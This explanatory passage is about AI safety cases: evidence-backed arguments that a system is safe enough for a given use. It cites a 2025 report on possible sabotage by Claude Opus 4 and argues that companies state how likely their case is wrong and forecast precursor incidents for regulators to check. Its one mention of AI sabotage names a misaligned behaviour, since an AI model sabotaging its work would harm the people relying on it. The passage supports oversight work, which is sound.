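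Some companies also make safety cases, which are explicit arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's 2025 report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4 is an argument of this kind. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that people who make safety cases can rarely be certain of their claims and should treat their confidence formally. An AI company could follow that advice by stating how likely its case is to be wrong. It could also predict how many precursors of each kind its systems will cause in the coming year. Regulators could check that prediction long before anyone could check a yearly risk of 1 in a million.
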